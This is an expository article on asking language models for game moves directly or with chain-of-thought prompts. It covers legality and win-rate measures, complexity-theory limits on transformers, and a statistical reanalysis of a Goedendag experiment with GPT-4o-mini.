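# Direct Answers and Chain-of-Thought Prompts When Language Models Choose Moves in Games

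## The task and the two ways of asking

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. If someone gives it the rules of a board game, describes the position and asks what to play, it will name a move. Researchers have tried this with chess, Ludo, tic-tac-toe and previously unpublished games. Games suit this research because an ordinary program can check each answer against the rules and keep the score.

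A direct query gives the model the rules and the position and asks for a move immediately. A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt has the model write out some reasoning before it names its move. With either prompt, the model can choose an illegal move or a legal one that loses the game. Reasoning may fix one of these errors without fixing the other, so they should be counted separately.

### Games, states and legal moves

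*Reasoning, Memorization, and Fine-Tuning Language Models for Non-Cooperative Games* (Yang, Berthellemy and Topcu, 2024) defines a game formally. A game has a set of players P, a set of states Q and a set of actions A. A state is a full description of the current position, such as the contents of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe and whose turn it is. A transition function T takes a state, a player and an action and returns the next state. When a state ends the game, a function U gives each player a payoff, for instance 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Games with hidden pieces also need a function that specifies what each player can see.

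The written rules are a function too:

R : Q × P → pow(A)

Here pow(A) is the set of all subsets of A. Given a state and a player, R returns the set of legal moves, which are the actions that player may take in that state. Researchers in automated planning call these actions "applicable". A model playing for player p in state q therefore has to name an action in R(q, p) that maximizes p's payoff.

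A rulebook in ordinary prose describes R without listing its values, so the player has to work them out. Some researchers write the rules in logic instead. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, used a formal language in which a relation named "legal" links a player to an action. A program can derive every legal move from such rules, which gives an exact answer to compare with the model's.

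### One position, two prompts

Take this tic-tac-toe position, with the empty squares numbered and X to move:

```
 X | 2 | O
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | X | 9
```

The legal moves are R(q, X) = {2, 4, 6, 7, 9}. The centre, square 5, is illegal because O already holds it. O threatens to complete the diagonal 3-5-7, so 2, 4, 6 and 9 are legal moves that lose on the next turn. Square 7 blocks the diagonal and also gives X two threats, down the left side and along the bottom. O can stop only one, so 7 wins.

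Here are the two prompts for it.

| | Direct query | CoT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Players take turns to mark an empty square. Three of your own marks in a line win. | The same |
| State | Squares run from 1 (top left) to 9 (bottom right). X holds 1 and 8. O holds 3 and 5. X is to move. | The same |
| Request | Which square should X take? Reply with the number only. | Describe the board. List every square X may take. Pick the one most likely to win. Then name it. |

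With the CoT prompt, a model might write that O needs only square 7 to win, that five squares are free, and that playing 7 blocks O, and then answer 7. The text before the final move is the reasoning trace. The CoT prompt in the table is game-specific because it lists the sub-questions to answer. A generic one would tell the model only to think step by step. Yang and colleagues used both kinds of prompt in the table for Goedendag, an unreleased variant of Stratego.

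The standard prompt in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) is a request for the strongest move and a short justification. Such a prompt is a CoT prompt only if the model writes the justification first, because reasons written after the move cannot change it.

### Which jobs the prompt leaves to the model

To name a good move, a model has to read the state, find the legal moves and choose among them. It can do well at one step and badly at the next. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gave models a chess position and a square, and asked which piece stood there and where it could legally go. DeepSeek-V3 named the piece correctly 97.0% of the time but found only 75.3% of the legal moves.

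Prompts differ in how much of this work they do for the model. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), each prompt showed the board and a list of legal moves and asked for a number from the list, with no other text, so the model only had to read the board and choose. In *LLM CHESS*, by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), the model could request the board, request the list of legal moves, or move. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a set of test positions from the dice game Ludo, models had to work out the legal moves from the rules. In the "Blindfold" mode of ChessArena, the model received only the moves so far and had to reconstruct the position before choosing a move.

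Including a list of legal moves in the prompt makes the largest difference to whether the model names a legal move. When Liu and colleagues supplied the list, GPT-4.1 named a legal chess move in 97.5% of 1,000 positions, compared with 71.6% without it. The list did not visibly improve the quality of play. GPT-4.1 chose one of the three best moves, as ranked by the chess engine Stockfish, 25.9% of the time with the list and 29.3% without. A player choosing uniformly at random among the legal moves did so 14.8% of the time. In the tic-tac-toe prompt, adding "Squares 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9 are empty" would serve the same purpose as the list. Comparing a direct query that includes the list with a CoT prompt that lacks it measures the effect of two changes at once.

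The notation used for the board can also affect how well a model plays. Kolasani and colleagues tested several notations, each over 30 games against a random player. On a scale where 50 means as many wins as losses, OpenAI's o4-mini at its low reasoning setting scored 73.3 with a board drawn in chess symbols and 95.0 with the position in a standard one-line code. Grok 3 Mini's score changed little, from 61.7 to 63.3.

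### Where chain-of-thought prompting came from

Chain-of-thought prompting began with school arithmetic. The usual practice at the time was to put a few example questions and their answers in the prompt, followed by the new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of working before each example's answer. Eight such examples more than doubled the score of the largest models on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. An earlier form of the idea was the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes as intermediate computations, aimed mostly at programs.

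Two of the checks in that work are relevant to games. The benefit vanished when the researchers put the working after the answer, and also when they replaced the working with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation that solves the problem. They took this to mean that the gain came from writing out the steps before the answer. The benefit also depended on the problem and the model. Accuracy on one-step problems rose little or fell, and models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and lost accuracy. In one worked example, which is close to choosing a move, a person asks a robot for something that isn't a fruit, and the model explains its choice of an energy bar before it writes a plan to find it, pick it up and deliver it.

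A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed that text back with a second prompt to get the final answer. An OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples still did better (93.0% and 48.7%), and the sentence did not help on common-sense questions. These figures are for 2022 models and are out of date, but the game studies still use both styles of prompt.

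Prompting a model to reason differs from training it to reason, although the resulting text can look similar. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates prompts that draw reasoning out of a model from training that improves the reasoning through expert demonstrations or trial and error. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) are early models trained to reason. They write out their reasoning in a separate space before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it, and some later models let the user switch this on or off. A model told to "Reply with the number only" may therefore already have reasoned at length before it replies, which makes the prompt a direct query only in its wording. ChessArena avoids this problem in its direct-answer "Bullet" results, which all come from models that Liu and colleagues class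 as non-thinking.

### Measures of legality

The illegal-move rate is the share of a player's proposed moves that break the rules, but researchers count it differently. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* treats an answer with no readable move as illegal, while Liu and colleagues count unreadable answers separately. In their tournament, OpenAI's o3, playing without a list of legal moves, gave an illegal move in 1.6% of its attempts and an answer in the wrong format in 51.1%. Counting both as illegal would raise its rate to more than half. Yang and colleagues describe their error rate as rule-breaking actions divided by all actions, but their formula adds the two players' separate shares, so the result is not directly comparable with either of the other two rates.

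The choice of positions also matters. In *LUDOBENCH*, Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time in positions where the dice roll would carry a piece past the finishing square.

In a harder test, the model must list every legal move. The exact-set rate is the share of states for which it lists all the legal moves and no others. A more lenient measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of moves that appear in both the model's list and the true one by the number that appear in either. If a model lists {2, 4, 6, 9} for the position above, it scores 4/5 on the Jaccard index but fails the exact-set test. All four moves are legal, but the one it left out is the only one that wins. Świechowski and colleagues found a similar gap between the two measures in chess, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.783 on the Jaccard index and listed the exact set in 15% of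 states. A model with a low exact-set rate often chooses from an incomplete or incorrect list, but it can still play legally, since a turn requires only one legal move.

### Measures of strength

For the quality of play the usual figure is the win rate, and here draws cause trouble. Yang and colleagues leave them out:

win rate = wins / (wins + losses)

Kolasani and colleagues in effect count a draw as half a win:

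score = ½ × (wins − losses) / games + ½

A player with 10 wins, 5 losses and 25 draws gets 67% by the first formula and 56% by the second.

Elo ratings allow comparison across opponents of different strength. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating Rᵢ, the expected score, with a draw again worth half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵢ − R)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Kolasani and colleagues had models play an engine at several fixed strengths, then solved for the rating R that best fitted the results. Liu and colleagues used Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. A rating has meaning only within its pool of opponents. For example, Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players, is rated about 1600 on a site where people play but reached 2220 among the language models of ChessArena.

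### After an illegal move

A game cannot continue from an illegal move, so the harness, the program that gives the model the game states and reads its moves, needs a rule for handling one. It can declare the game lost (forfeit), ask the model again (retry), or play a random legal move for the model (random replacement). Yang and colleagues used random replacement. In ChessArena, a player forfeited after five failed retries. In LLM CHESS, the model lost after three failed attempts at a valid action or after ten rounds of conversation without a move.

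The same bad answer leads to a different result under each choice. Suppose a model playing X answers "5" in the tic-tac-toe position and both sides play perfectly afterwards. The model loses under forfeit. Random replacement gives it a one-in-five chance of landing on square 7 and winning. With a retry it may win or lose, depending on how it responds to being told that 5 is taken, information that a model with a legal first answer never receives.

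ChessArena shows how large this effect can be in practice. In 284 games, its random player won 91, lost 67 and drew 126. Excluding draws, its win rate was 58%, even though it only picks legal moves at random. But 87 of the 91 wins were forfeits, games in which a language model had used up its retries. The random player delivered checkmate four times and was checkmated 67 times, so its win rate in games decided by checkmate was under 6%. With random replacement, the 87 forfeited games would have continued, with unknown results. The ratings also reflect the forfeits, with the random player at 1524, above Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model that was given the list of legal moves.

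When illegal moves forfeit the game, the win rate therefore becomes largely a second measure of legality. Replacing illegal moves with random legal ones instead hides them, and the more often a model breaks the rules, the more its record reflects moves the harness chose.

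## What theory says about answering at once and reasoning first

Some steps in choosing a move can be done at the same time, but others must be done in order because they depend on earlier results. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, have worked out how much step-by-step work a language model can do before it writes anything, and how much more it can do by writing. Their theorems describe what the best possible network of a given type can do, so they set limits for real models but don't predict their scores.

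### One pass or many

Most language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them all at the same time in each layer, where every token position can collect information from earlier ones. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, which completes one pass. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that with L layers, information goes through at most L processing steps per pass, however long the prompt is. A longer prompt only adds work done in parallel.

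To get more steps, the model has to write a token and run the whole stack again with that token as part of its input, so a reasoning trace of T tokens gives T passes in a row. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this an increase in "effective depth". In the earlier tic-tac-toe position, a model with 50 layers that answers "7" immediately has 50 steps to find O's threat, find the block and notice that the block also makes two threats. If it first writes that O needs only square 7, every later pass can start from that finding.

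A chess move such as "e2e4" may take several tokens, so even a direct query can involve a few passes through the model. A proof by He and colleagues shows that any fixed number of passes has the same kind of limit as a single pass.

### What each length of reasoning can solve

The proofs compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from its input to its output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve while their size grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. The gates in these circuits can take any number of inputs, and the circuits can also use majority gates, which test whether most of their inputs are 1. Informally, a very large team working simultaneously could solve a TC0 problem in a few rounds. P is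 the class of problems that an ordinary computer, taking one step at a time, can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes before answering:

| Steps written, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
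| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, about log n bits |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, such as following a list of updates to a system with a fixed number of states, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The upper limits apply to transformers that store each number with about log n bits. The positive results also need a few idealisations, such as attention heads that average equally over the positions they select and a slightly more general form of the usual normalisation step. Merrill and Sabharwal show how, under those conditions, a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token the transformer writes records one change to the machine's memory, and later passes use these records to work out the memory's current contents.

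*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the network stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Under this assumption, a single pass is weaker still. It stays within AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates, and cannot compute whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. With T written steps, however, a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing the value of one gate at a time, though the construction allows a different network for each input length. Very short traces add little because there are only polynomially many possible traces of about log n tokens, so a shallow circuit can try them all at once.

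Feng and colleagues studied arithmetic expressions and sets of linear equations, using whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime. They proved that no transformer of fixed depth can directly answer every problem of either kind unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. A transformer of constant size can solve both kinds by writing out the working, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. Transformers they trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions learned the tasks.

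The negative results for arithmetic and equations depend on an unproved conjecture, TC0 ≠ NC1. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows roughly with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe the conjecture, but *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes the kind of lower bound needed to prove it as a central open problem. Widely held conjectures in this field can turn out to be false. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

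### Finding the position and the legal moves

When the prompt gives the full state and the rules are fixed and simple, checking whether a move is legal takes few sequential steps. In tic-tac-toe, a move is legal if the square is empty. A rook in chess may move if the squares on its path are empty, its own side does not occupy the target square, and no enemy piece attacks its king afterwards. Each condition is a short combination of ANDs and ORs over the squares, and a circuit can test every candidate move at the same time, even on a much larger board. These checks are in TC0. Li and colleagues proved that a network can solve any problem in TC0 in one pass if its internal vectors are wide enough. So in principle, a model can play legally in such games without writing any reasoning.

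The state has to be complete, though. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) defines a chess state as including whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, whether an en passant capture is available, and two move counters. A diagram of the pieces omits all of these. If the prompt doesn't give the castling rights separately, the model has to work them out from the earlier moves.

In ChessArena's "Blindfold" mode, the model has to recover the whole position from the moves played so far. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that this task can be inherently serial. In their construction, Black has a rook on a8 and queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. In a sequence of twelve moves, six by each side, Black swaps the pieces on a8 and c8 while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1, and everything else ends where it started. Other sequences swap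 other pairs. A long game made of such sequences works like a shell game with five cups, and to work out whether the rook ends on a8, a model has to follow all the swaps.

The five-cup problem is NC1-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no single transformer can follow such games of every length in one pass. The proof uses a notation that gives only the squares a piece leaves and enters. Standard chess notation also names the type of piece, which may make the task easier.

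Writing the position after each move avoids this limit because the model applies only one move at a time. The trace grows in proportion to the length of the game, which gives the model enough steps for this kind of problem, according to the table above.

### Choosing the best move

Some good moves take little calculation. In tic-tac-toe, a player can find an immediate win by checking each of the eight lines for two of their own marks and an empty square. Looking further ahead is harder because a move forces a win only if the player has a good answer to every reply, and to every reply after that, and the number of continuations multiplies with each turn.

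Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, in chess generalised to boards of any size, deciding whether a player can force a win is EXPTIME-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, which are provably outside P. Since transformers that write polynomially many steps can solve only problems in P, no reasoning trace of polynomial length is enough to guarantee perfect play.

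The theorem does not apply directly to ordinary chess, which has only 64 squares, and it does not rule out good but imperfect play. Written reasoning can help with problems of intermediate difficulty, where the player can solve small parts first and reuse the answers. This method is called dynamic programming, and one example is solving a small endgame backwards from its final positions. Feng and colleagues proved that transformers can carry out a broad class of such calculations in writing. They also showed, again assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, that transformers cannot in general answer at least one problem in this class directly.

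### Rules supplied in the prompt

A network that plays only chess can store the rules in its weights, but a model that receives the rules in its prompt has to interpret any game's rules with the same weights. If the rules are short lists of conditions on the state, interpreting them adds little computation. But rules can also nest conditions inside other conditions, and evaluating logical formulas with unlimited nesting is NC1-complete.

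Recursive rules, which refer back to themselves, are a clearer case. Suppose that a player may place a stone only next to a "supplied" stone, and that a stone is supplied if it touches the player's home edge or another supplied stone of the same colour. To check one move, the model may have to follow a chain of stones across the whole board. On a large enough board, the chain can be too long for any fixed number of layers to follow. A model that writes down each supplied stone as it finds it can keep following the chain.

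In the general case, recursive rules take the form "if A and B hold, then C holds", where C may be a condition in another rule. Logicians call these Horn clauses. Merrill and Sabharwal note that deciding whether a set of them is consistent is P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in P. A model can't do this in one pass for all inputs unless TC0 and P are the same class, but a polynomial number of written steps is enough. The game rules that Świechowski and colleagues wrote in logic are broadly of this type, with variables that can expand into many more individual facts.

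Theory therefore gives a reason to expect CoT prompts to help models choose legal moves when a game's rules are recursive or the model has to reconstruct the position, but it gives no reason to expect this in tic-tac-toe when the prompt includes the board.

### Why the theorems do not predict accuracy

The theorems concern all possible inputs as their length grows without limit. Games in actual tests are short, so a model with many layers may handle all of them in one pass. Even on long inputs, a shallow method that fails in the worst case may almost always succeed. He and colleagues therefore define the "ceiling" of a task as the best average accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. The ceiling is close to 100% for some serial tasks, but if TC0 ≠ NC1, it is no better than guessing for others, such as a version of the five-cup problem with random shuffles.

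They trained small transformers on that problem, and those that wrote out each intermediate result were always right. When the researchers erased these results before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. In a similar test on open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, erasing the reasoning lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. These models therefore relied on their reasoning, but another model might be able to answer directly, because the ceiling for these benchmarks is unknown.

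A network may also fail to learn a method it could in principle carry out. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained transformers on two shuffling problems, one NC1-complete and one in TC0. For both, the number of layers needed for 90% accuracy rose with the length of the sequence, even though a shallow circuit can solve the TC0 problem. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same reservation about CoT, since they proved that suitable networks exist but not that training will find them or that a prompt will make a model write the right steps. DeepSeek-V3 is a practical example, as it scored 75.3% at finding a chess piece's legal moves, a task that needs only a shallow computation.

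### Errors in the written steps

Each written step is also a chance to make a mistake. Suppose that a model lists 30 candidate moves and checks the legality of each one with 98% accuracy, and that its errors are independent. The probability that all 30 checks are right is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

The model's exact-set rate would therefore be about 55%. But to name a legal move, it needs only one correct check, the one for the move it plays. If 20 of the candidates are legal and 10 are not, the model marks an average of 19.6 legal moves and 0.2 illegal moves as legal. If it then picks at random from the marked moves, its choice is illegal only about 1% of the time.

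A model playing to win does not pick at random, and one hypothesis is that choosing the strongest-looking move could make illegal moves more common by favouring those wrongly marked as legal. Rules often forbid moves that would otherwise be very strong, such as capturing a queen with a piece that has to stay put to shield its own king. In the example, the probability that at least one of the 10 illegal moves is wrongly marked as legal is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If such a move always looked best, the illegal-move rate would be 18%, compared with 1% with random choice. This arithmetic shows how large the effect could be under these assumptions, but it is not evidence that models behave this way.

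Mistakes do more damage when each step builds on the last. A model that writes out the updated board after each of 40 moves, with 98% accuracy per update, makes no errors about 45% of the time. After one error, every later board is likely to be wrong unless the model notices and fixes it. The same model might do even worse if it worked out the final position in one pass, so whether writing helps depends on how its accuracy across all the steps compares with its accuracy in a single pass.

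### Networks trained on a single game

Some networks play mostly legal moves without writing any reasoning. The best-known example is OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer from 2023 with about 25 million parameters. It learned the board game Othello from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its only input is the list of moves so far. To predict a legal move, it has to find an empty square where the player whose turn it is would trap a line of the opponent's discs.

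*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, November 2026) measured the probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. It stayed low but rose as the games went on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The paper also found that a simple classifier could tell legal from illegal moves using the network's internal activity. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so the network's eight layers can reconstruct the board fairly well even though they have to do it in one pass.

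A network can score well on legality without having learned the rules in general. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on real championship games. The model predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small share of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

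In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on Stockfish's valuations to estimate the value of a chess move without searching through continuations. The network is evidence that a model can choose strong moves without written reasoning, but it is little evidence that a model can keep to legal ones, because an outside program supplied the legal moves. To finish games it was winning, the network also needed Stockfish to choose among its top five moves when all of them had a winning probability above 99%.

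Later in 2024, *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues) described MAV, a DeepMind network that worked without either kind of help. MAV learned chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. In a single call, it can list every legal move with an estimated value and then name the best one. This falls between a direct answer and reasoning, since the model writes the list before it chooses.

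The researchers randomised the order of the moves in MAV's training lists to reduce errors, because with a fixed order the model could not go back to a legal move it had skipped. They also trained it to write out a small search, with possible moves, replies and their values. In one chess position, MAV's immediate valuation put the wrong move first, while the written search found the only winning move. The model played better as its search budget grew.

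All these networks learned from large collections of positions or games played under the same few sets of rules. A general language model given an unpublished game has only the written rules to work from.

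## A direct comparison in Goedendag, a game the model had not seen

In October 2024, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose OpenAI model released that July, the rules of an unpublished board game called Goedendag. They compared a direct query with a game-specific CoT prompt. The model broke the rules more often with the CoT prompt, and this difference is probably real. It also seemed to lose slightly less, but that difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

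### The game

Goedendag is a variant of Stratego played on hexagonal tiles. In Stratego, each player has pieces of different ranks and can see only the ranks of their own pieces. When one piece attacks another, the higher rank usually wins. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) gives the number of possible states as 10⁵³⁵ for Stratego and 10¹⁶⁴ for a form of Texas Hold 'em poker.

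The hidden ranks hardly affect whether a move is legal, but they do affect how good it is. A piece may move onto any tile it can reach unless another piece from its own side is there, whatever the rank of an enemy piece on that tile. But if the move is an attack, the enemy piece's rank largely decides whether it is a good idea, and the player has to guess that rank.

Yang and colleagues used 4x4 and 10x10 boards, with the pieces in random starting positions. They did not report separate results for the two sizes, so it is unclear whether the CoT prompt did worse on the larger board, where a player can have many more moves.

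An unpublished game is useful because a model can play a famous one partly from memory. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* found that models made illegal moves much more often as chess positions became less familiar. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning gave an illegal move in more than 10% of the unfamiliar positions, even though it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens for them as for familiar ones. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them may need longer in an unfamiliar position but should not break them more often.

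GPT-4o-mini's training data very likely included text about Stratego, a similar game, so Goedendag was not completely new to it. This may have helped the model with strategy but caused trouble with movement, because a piece in the open has four neighbouring squares on Stratego's square grid and six neighbouring tiles on Goedendag's hexagonal one.

### The prompts

Both prompts start with the written rules and a description of the current state. The direct query then asks, "What action should the current player take?" The CoT prompt gives four instructions instead:

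1. Describe the board.
2. Describe all the actions that the rules allow.
3. Select the action most likely to win.
4. Describe the selected action.

In both cases the model writes its move in ordinary language, for example that the Rank 1 piece goes from (0,0) to (1,0).

The direct query has no instruction to reply with the move alone. Chat models often explain their answers without being asked, so GPT-4o-mini may have written some reasoning with both prompts. The token counts are consistent with this. A CoT prompt should make the model write more, but the direct query used more tokens per game (7,481) than the CoT prompt (6,976). Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

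Other explanations are possible. The count is per game, so the CoT games may have been shorter. If the count includes the prompts, most of it could be the rules and the state, which are sent again on every turn. But if the model was already explaining its moves in response to the direct query, the experiment compared two styles of written reasoning and provides little evidence about answering without any.

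### Results

With each prompt, the model played against a system of four language-model agents that Yang and colleagues had designed. A random player also played against this system, but the two prompts were never tested against each other. Each pairing consisted of five sets of 40 games, with half of each set on each board. When a player gave an illegal move, the harness replaced it with a random legal one. Games without a winner did not count towards the win rate.

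| Player | Error rate | Tokens per game | Four-agent system's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct query | 0.210 | 7,481 | 0.647 ± 0.225 |
| CoT prompt | 0.362 | 6,976 | 0.611 ± 0.201 |
| Random player | – | – | 0.662 ± 0.136 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the five sets.

The error rate was 1.7 times as high with the CoT prompt as with the direct query, but the four-agent system beat the CoT player 3.6 percentage points less often than it beat the direct-query player. Taken at face value, these results mean the CoT instructions made the model worse at following the rules but slightly better at winning.

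Results against a player that picks legal moves at random make this reading look doubtful. The four-agent system's win rate against the random player was only 1.5 points higher than against the direct query and 5.1 points higher than against the CoT prompt. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have played no better than random with either prompt.

### Are the win rates different?

The standard deviations show how much the win rate varied from one set of games to the next. To compare two averages, one needs their standard errors, which estimate how much each average would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. For k sets with standard deviation SD,

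SE = SD / √k

This gives 0.225/√5 ≈ 0.101 for the games against the direct query and 0.201/√5 ≈ 0.090 for those against the CoT prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two independent results:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(0.101² + 0.090²) ≈ 0.135

The gap of 0.036 is about a quarter of one standard error. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors to each side) runs from −0.23 to +0.30, where positive numbers favour the CoT prompt. The results are therefore compatible with a large benefit from the CoT prompt, a large harm or no effect.

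This interval is probably still too narrow. The figure of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve, but there are only five values here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated model tests for which they knew the true score, and found that intervals of this kind usually understate the uncertainty in small samples. Even with 100 independent questions, a 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Correcting for grouped questions did not solve the problem when there was little data.

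Each pairing had 200 games, not five, but counting them all does not change the comparison of the prompts. If every game were an independent trial with a winner, the standard error would be about 0.034 for each win rate and about 0.048 for the difference, which is still larger than the gap.

Whether games or sets are the unit of analysis does matter for the four-agent system. With 200 independent games, its win rates would be clearly above 0.5 against all three opponents. With only five sets as the unit, the standard error has to be multiplied by 2.78, and all three confidence intervals include 0.5. Yang and colleagues describe the system's win rates as significantly higher than its opponents', which holds only if the games within a set were independent.

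The spread between sets suggests that the games were not independent, or that few of them counted toward the win rate. With a win rate of 0.647, chance alone would give sets of 40 independent games a standard deviation of about 0.076, a third of the reported 0.225. The games in a set may have had something in common, such as a starting position. Or many games may have ended without a winner and been left out of the win rate. If only about five games per set counted, chance alone could produce a spread this large.

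Miller recommends calculating in advance how much data a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.036 at the 5% significance level, Yang and colleagues would have needed about 2,800 independent games per prompt, counting only games with a winner. They would have needed about 550 sets of 40 games per prompt if the sets varied as much as theirs did. Miller also advises giving both competitors the same questions and analysing the differences question by question. In Goedendag, this would mean using the same starting positions for both prompts, so that a lucky or unlucky start affects both equally.

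### Are the error rates different?

The gap in error rates, 0.152, is much larger. The CoT prompt does worse on every reading, but the gap is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues' formula adds the two players' shares of illegal moves. If the reported figures describe one player only, the CoT player broke the rules on about 36% of its moves and the direct-query player on 21%. If they also include the four-agent opponent, whose own rate was 5.75%, the two prompts' rates would be about 30% and 15%. If each prompt played against itself for this measurement, the rates would be half the reported ones, 18% and 10.5%.

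The paper does not report the spread of the error rates, but its maximum can be calculated. A player's share of illegal moves in a game lies between 0 and 1, so if its average is m, its standard deviation is at most √(m(1 − m)). This is 0.41 for the direct query and 0.48 for the CoT prompt. Over 200 independent games, the standard error of the difference would be at most 0.045, and the gap of 0.152 is 3.4 times that. If each figure is the sum of two players' shares, the gap is 2.2 times the maximum standard error. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, unless games in the same set were as closely related as the win rates suggest they might have been.

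The CoT instructions may have caused some of the errors. They have the model list every legal move and then pick the most promising one, which is a demanding way to find a single legal move. If pieces move one tile at a time, ten pieces in open space have up to 60 moves. Chess models often get such lists wrong, and picking the most promising entry can favour moves listed by mistake. In Goedendag, a model that wrongly treats a tile held by its own piece as empty might list a move onto that tile and then choose it. Yang and colleagues scored only the final moves, not the lists, so this explanation is untested.

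### What random replacement hides

On the simplest reading of the error rates, the harness chose more than a third of the CoT player's moves at random. The CoT player's own legal moves may have been better than the direct-query player's, and the random moves may have lowered its win rate. Or the random moves may have done no harm because the model's own choices were no better than random. The win rates are too noisy to distinguish these possibilities.

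Under a forfeit rule the results would have been very different, because a player using either prompt would have lost almost every game. Suppose a player has 20 turns in a game and its errors are independent. With an illegal-move rate of 0.210, it would finish 0.9% of its games without an illegal move. With a rate of 0.362, it would do so about once in 8,000 games. The four-agent system, with a rate of 0.0575, would do so in only 31% of its games.

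### The four-agent system

Yang and colleagues' own system splits each turn into four tasks and gives each one to a separate language-model agent, in this case GPT-4o-mini with a different prompt:

1. The summary agent turns the state into a text description of the game.
2. The area agent picks the part of the board to play in.
3. The action agent picks a move within that area.
4. The validation agent approves the move, rejects it, or rejects the whole area.

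The last agent gives a reason when it rejects a choice, such as that one of the player's own pieces occupies the target tile, or that no piece in the chosen area can move. After a rejection, the system repeats the relevant step, and it plays a move only after the validation agent approves it. The design borrows from "tree of thoughts", a method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and can abandon the bad ones.

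The validation agent is another language model rather than a program that applies the rules, so it can approve illegal moves. The system's final error rate was 0.0575, about a quarter of the direct query's and less than a sixth of the CoT prompt's. The system used 26,211 tokens per game, nearly four times as many as the CoT prompt.

To see which steps mattered, Yang and colleagues removed the summary agent and the area agent in turn.

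| Version | Error rate | Tokens per game | Win rate against CoT prompt | Win rate against random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents | 0.0575 | 26,211 | 0.611 ± 0.201 | 0.662 ± 0.136 |
| No summary | 0.0417 | 17,881 | 0.586 ± 0.205 | 0.618 ± 0.217 |
| No area selection | 0.313 | 23,519 | 0.615 ± 0.231 | 0.633 ± 0.159 |

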